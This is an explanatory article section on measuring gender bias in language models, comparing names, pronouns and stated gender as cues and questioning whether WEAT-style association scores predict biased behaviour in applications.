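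The clearest gender differences involved non-binary users, who got different results from men, women or both in six of the eight tasks. With some cues, the models were over five percentage points less accurate for non-binary users than for men when judging medical claims or deciding who was at fault in a personal dispute. The differences were strongest when the prompt stated the user's gender.

These differences were not significant with names, so a study based only on names would have missed the problem. Weeber and colleagues had no names that identify people as non-binary, so they used names common to both women and men and labelled this group "unisex".

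Stating the user's gender does not necessarily give the most accurate measurement. Users seldom mention their gender before an unrelated question, and Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat such a statement as a request to take gender into account. If so, the large differences are real for users who state their gender but exaggerate the effect for everyone else.

### Names against pronouns

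*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, the hiring study described earlier, compared the two most common proxies by using one set of gendered names and one set of neutral names followed by pronouns. The table shows p-values for the difference between the salaries each model recommended for women and for men with the basic prompt. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

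| Model | Gendered names | Neutral names with "she/her" or "he/him" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 2 7B | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.30 | 0.18 |

A researcher would report a pay difference in two of the six models using only names, and in five using only pronouns. The proxies disagree less than this count suggests, because every model except Gemini generally recommended lower pay for women with either proxy. A p-value of 0.06 with one proxy and below 0.001 with the other also doesn't prove that the two effects differ, which would require testing the difference directly. However, the pay difference for Llama 2 7B and Mistral was about twice as large with pronouns as with names.

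Both sets have 25 names for each gender, so the number of names can't explain this. A pronoun may be a clearer cue than a name. The names also differ in age. The gendered ones were the most popular baby names of the 2000s, such as Madison and Ethan, while the neutral ones come from records going back to 1910 and include Johnnie, Marion and Ollie. The models may have associated the pronoun set with older applicants, and their bias could depend on age. A better design would add pronouns to the gendered names as well. Comparing the neutral names with and without pronouns would not solve the problem, because the names alone would not signal a gender.

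Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) also used two proxies in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* and found no significant effect with either. They asked 14 models to rate how likeable and approachable invented employees were, from 1 to 7. In one test, they swapped the names and pronouns in six profiles, so that Dominic became Dominique. The original profiles averaged 4.22 and the swapped ones 4.21. In the other test, one profile of "Alex Wilson" averaged 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they".

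This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the name test could not have detected a general preference for one gender. Half of the profiles were of men and half were of women, both before and after the swap. If the models added 0.3 points for every woman, the average scores before and after the swap would both rise by 0.15, and the difference between them would still be zero. Comparing each profile's female version with its male version would avoid the problem.

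The test with Alex Wilson does not have this flaw, but it covers only one profile. The human part of the study, in which 198 people rated the six profiles, used the same comparison as the name test and has the same flaw. Mahmud and colleagues warn against concluding that models or people are free of gender bias.

### Do associations predict biased behaviour?

The disagreements so far are between cues in a prompt, but an older dispute concerns word embeddings. Many researchers measured bias with seed lists, usually in the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), and assumed that lowering the score would make applications built on the embedding fairer.

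Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made embeddings more or less biased, for example by removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" from the training text, and used each embedding in a coreference system and a hate speech detector. They measured bias in coreference as the difference in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences, and bias in hate speech detection as the difference in performance between messages aimed at women and messages aimed at others.

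If WEAT predicted biased behaviour, its scores should have risen and fallen with these differences. For coreference, they did so moderately with one kind of embedding but not with another. For hate speech in English, the scores showed no overall relationship with the differences. In Spanish, WEAT scores for gender never correlated positively with bias in the application, and sometimes correlated negatively. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised researchers to test applications directly.

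Part of the problem was that the tests measured different things. The standard WEAT lists compare careers with family, and mathematics or science with the arts, while WinoBias is about particular occupations. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the experiment with word lists taken from the application tests. For WinoBias, these were its occupations and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT scores and gender bias in each application, across 45 versions of each kind of embedding.

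| Application | WEAT with standard lists | WEAT with words from the application test |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech detection | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

For coreference, the relationship between WEAT and measured bias went from almost none to strong when the word lists changed. This is partly a result of the design, because Katô and Miyao also used expanded versions of the lists to decide which associations to strengthen or weaken. With the WinoBias words, they were adjusting the same occupations that both tests then measured. The standard lists may hardly have changed the bias in those occupations, which would leave little change for WEAT to predict.

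Matching the lists did not help with hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that an offensive word alone does not make a message hateful, so associations between single words poorly predict what the detector will do. Even for coreference, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 10 points in F1. In that experiment, WEAT scores could be used to rank embeddings by bias, but not to establish that an embedding was fair.

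*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence on data in language models. An internal measure of gender bias correlated strongly with bias in applications when both used the same dataset. When the internal measure was calculated on WinoBias instead, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in application bias.

Newer models can also give different results in direct and indirect tests. *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai et al., 2025) describes how a model may reject a stereotype when asked about it directly, yet still link women and men with stereotypical words.

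A model's biased associations may not affect its decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested this with surnames typical of Chile's elite. For each surname, eight recent models divided 100 points among levels of social status. They gave high status between 6 and 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. When the same models scored otherwise identical applicants, for example for a job or a research fellowship, the surname made little difference. In five models, the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation between a model's associations and its decisions was 0.20, but with only eight models this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real link. The study tested class bias, and its result may not carry over to gender, which models may treat differently.

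### One gender bias or several?

One response to these disagreements is to keep the idea that a model has a gender bias but measure it with several proxies. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue, along with the range, instead of a single average. They also advise checking how clearly each cue signals the group and what else it changes in the prompt. Such comparisons should keep the question format and the order of options constant, since either can change the result.

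Tonneau and colleagues go further and argue that an apparent gender effect is a response to a particular signal, such as a name or a way of writing, and that no single effect of gender explains the responses to all such signals. If so, a model has no single true gender bias that researchers could estimate by averaging more proxies.

The evidence on whether proxies agree is mixed. Most of the gender gaps in the advice study were under 3%. If the models had almost no gender bias in these tasks, small side effects of each cue would be enough to push some ratios above 1 and others below it. These reversals don't show that proxies would also conflict where bias is large. In the hiring study, where some pay differences were clear, names and pronouns mostly gave results in the same direction. A better test would start with tasks where one proxy reveals a large gap and check whether the others reveal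 it too.

The argument is stronger against a single score. A company may reasonably want to know how its chatbot treats women overall, but the answer depends on how users reveal their gender. If *w*(*c*) is the share of users who reveal it through cue *c*, and *g*(*c*) is the gap between women and men with that cue, the overall gap is

*G* = Σ *w*(*c*) *g*(*c*).

Suppose 60% of users give only a name, and women and men in this group get equal results. Another 35% reveal their gender through earlier conversations, where women get results 2% worse than men's. The remaining 5% state their gender, and women among them get results 6% better. Weighting each group by its share of users gives an overall gap of 0.6 × 0 − 0.35 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = −0.4%, a slight disadvantage for women. A simple average of the three gaps gives +1.3%, an apparent advantage. Neither figure shows the 2% disadvantage for women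 in the second group.

Researchers rarely know these shares, and the formula assumes that each user reveals gender in only one way. A real user may give a name, mention a husband and have a long conversation history. Both large comparisons tested one type of cue at a time, so they provide no evidence about how cues combine.

Reporting several proxies side by side is therefore the better-supported practice, and it doesn't require researchers to decide whether the proxies all measure the same bias. Researchers still have to choose which results matter for a given system. If a hiring tool sees applicants' names but not their pronouns, a gap with names is direct evidence of unequal treatment, while a gap that appears only with pronouns is a reason for further testing.
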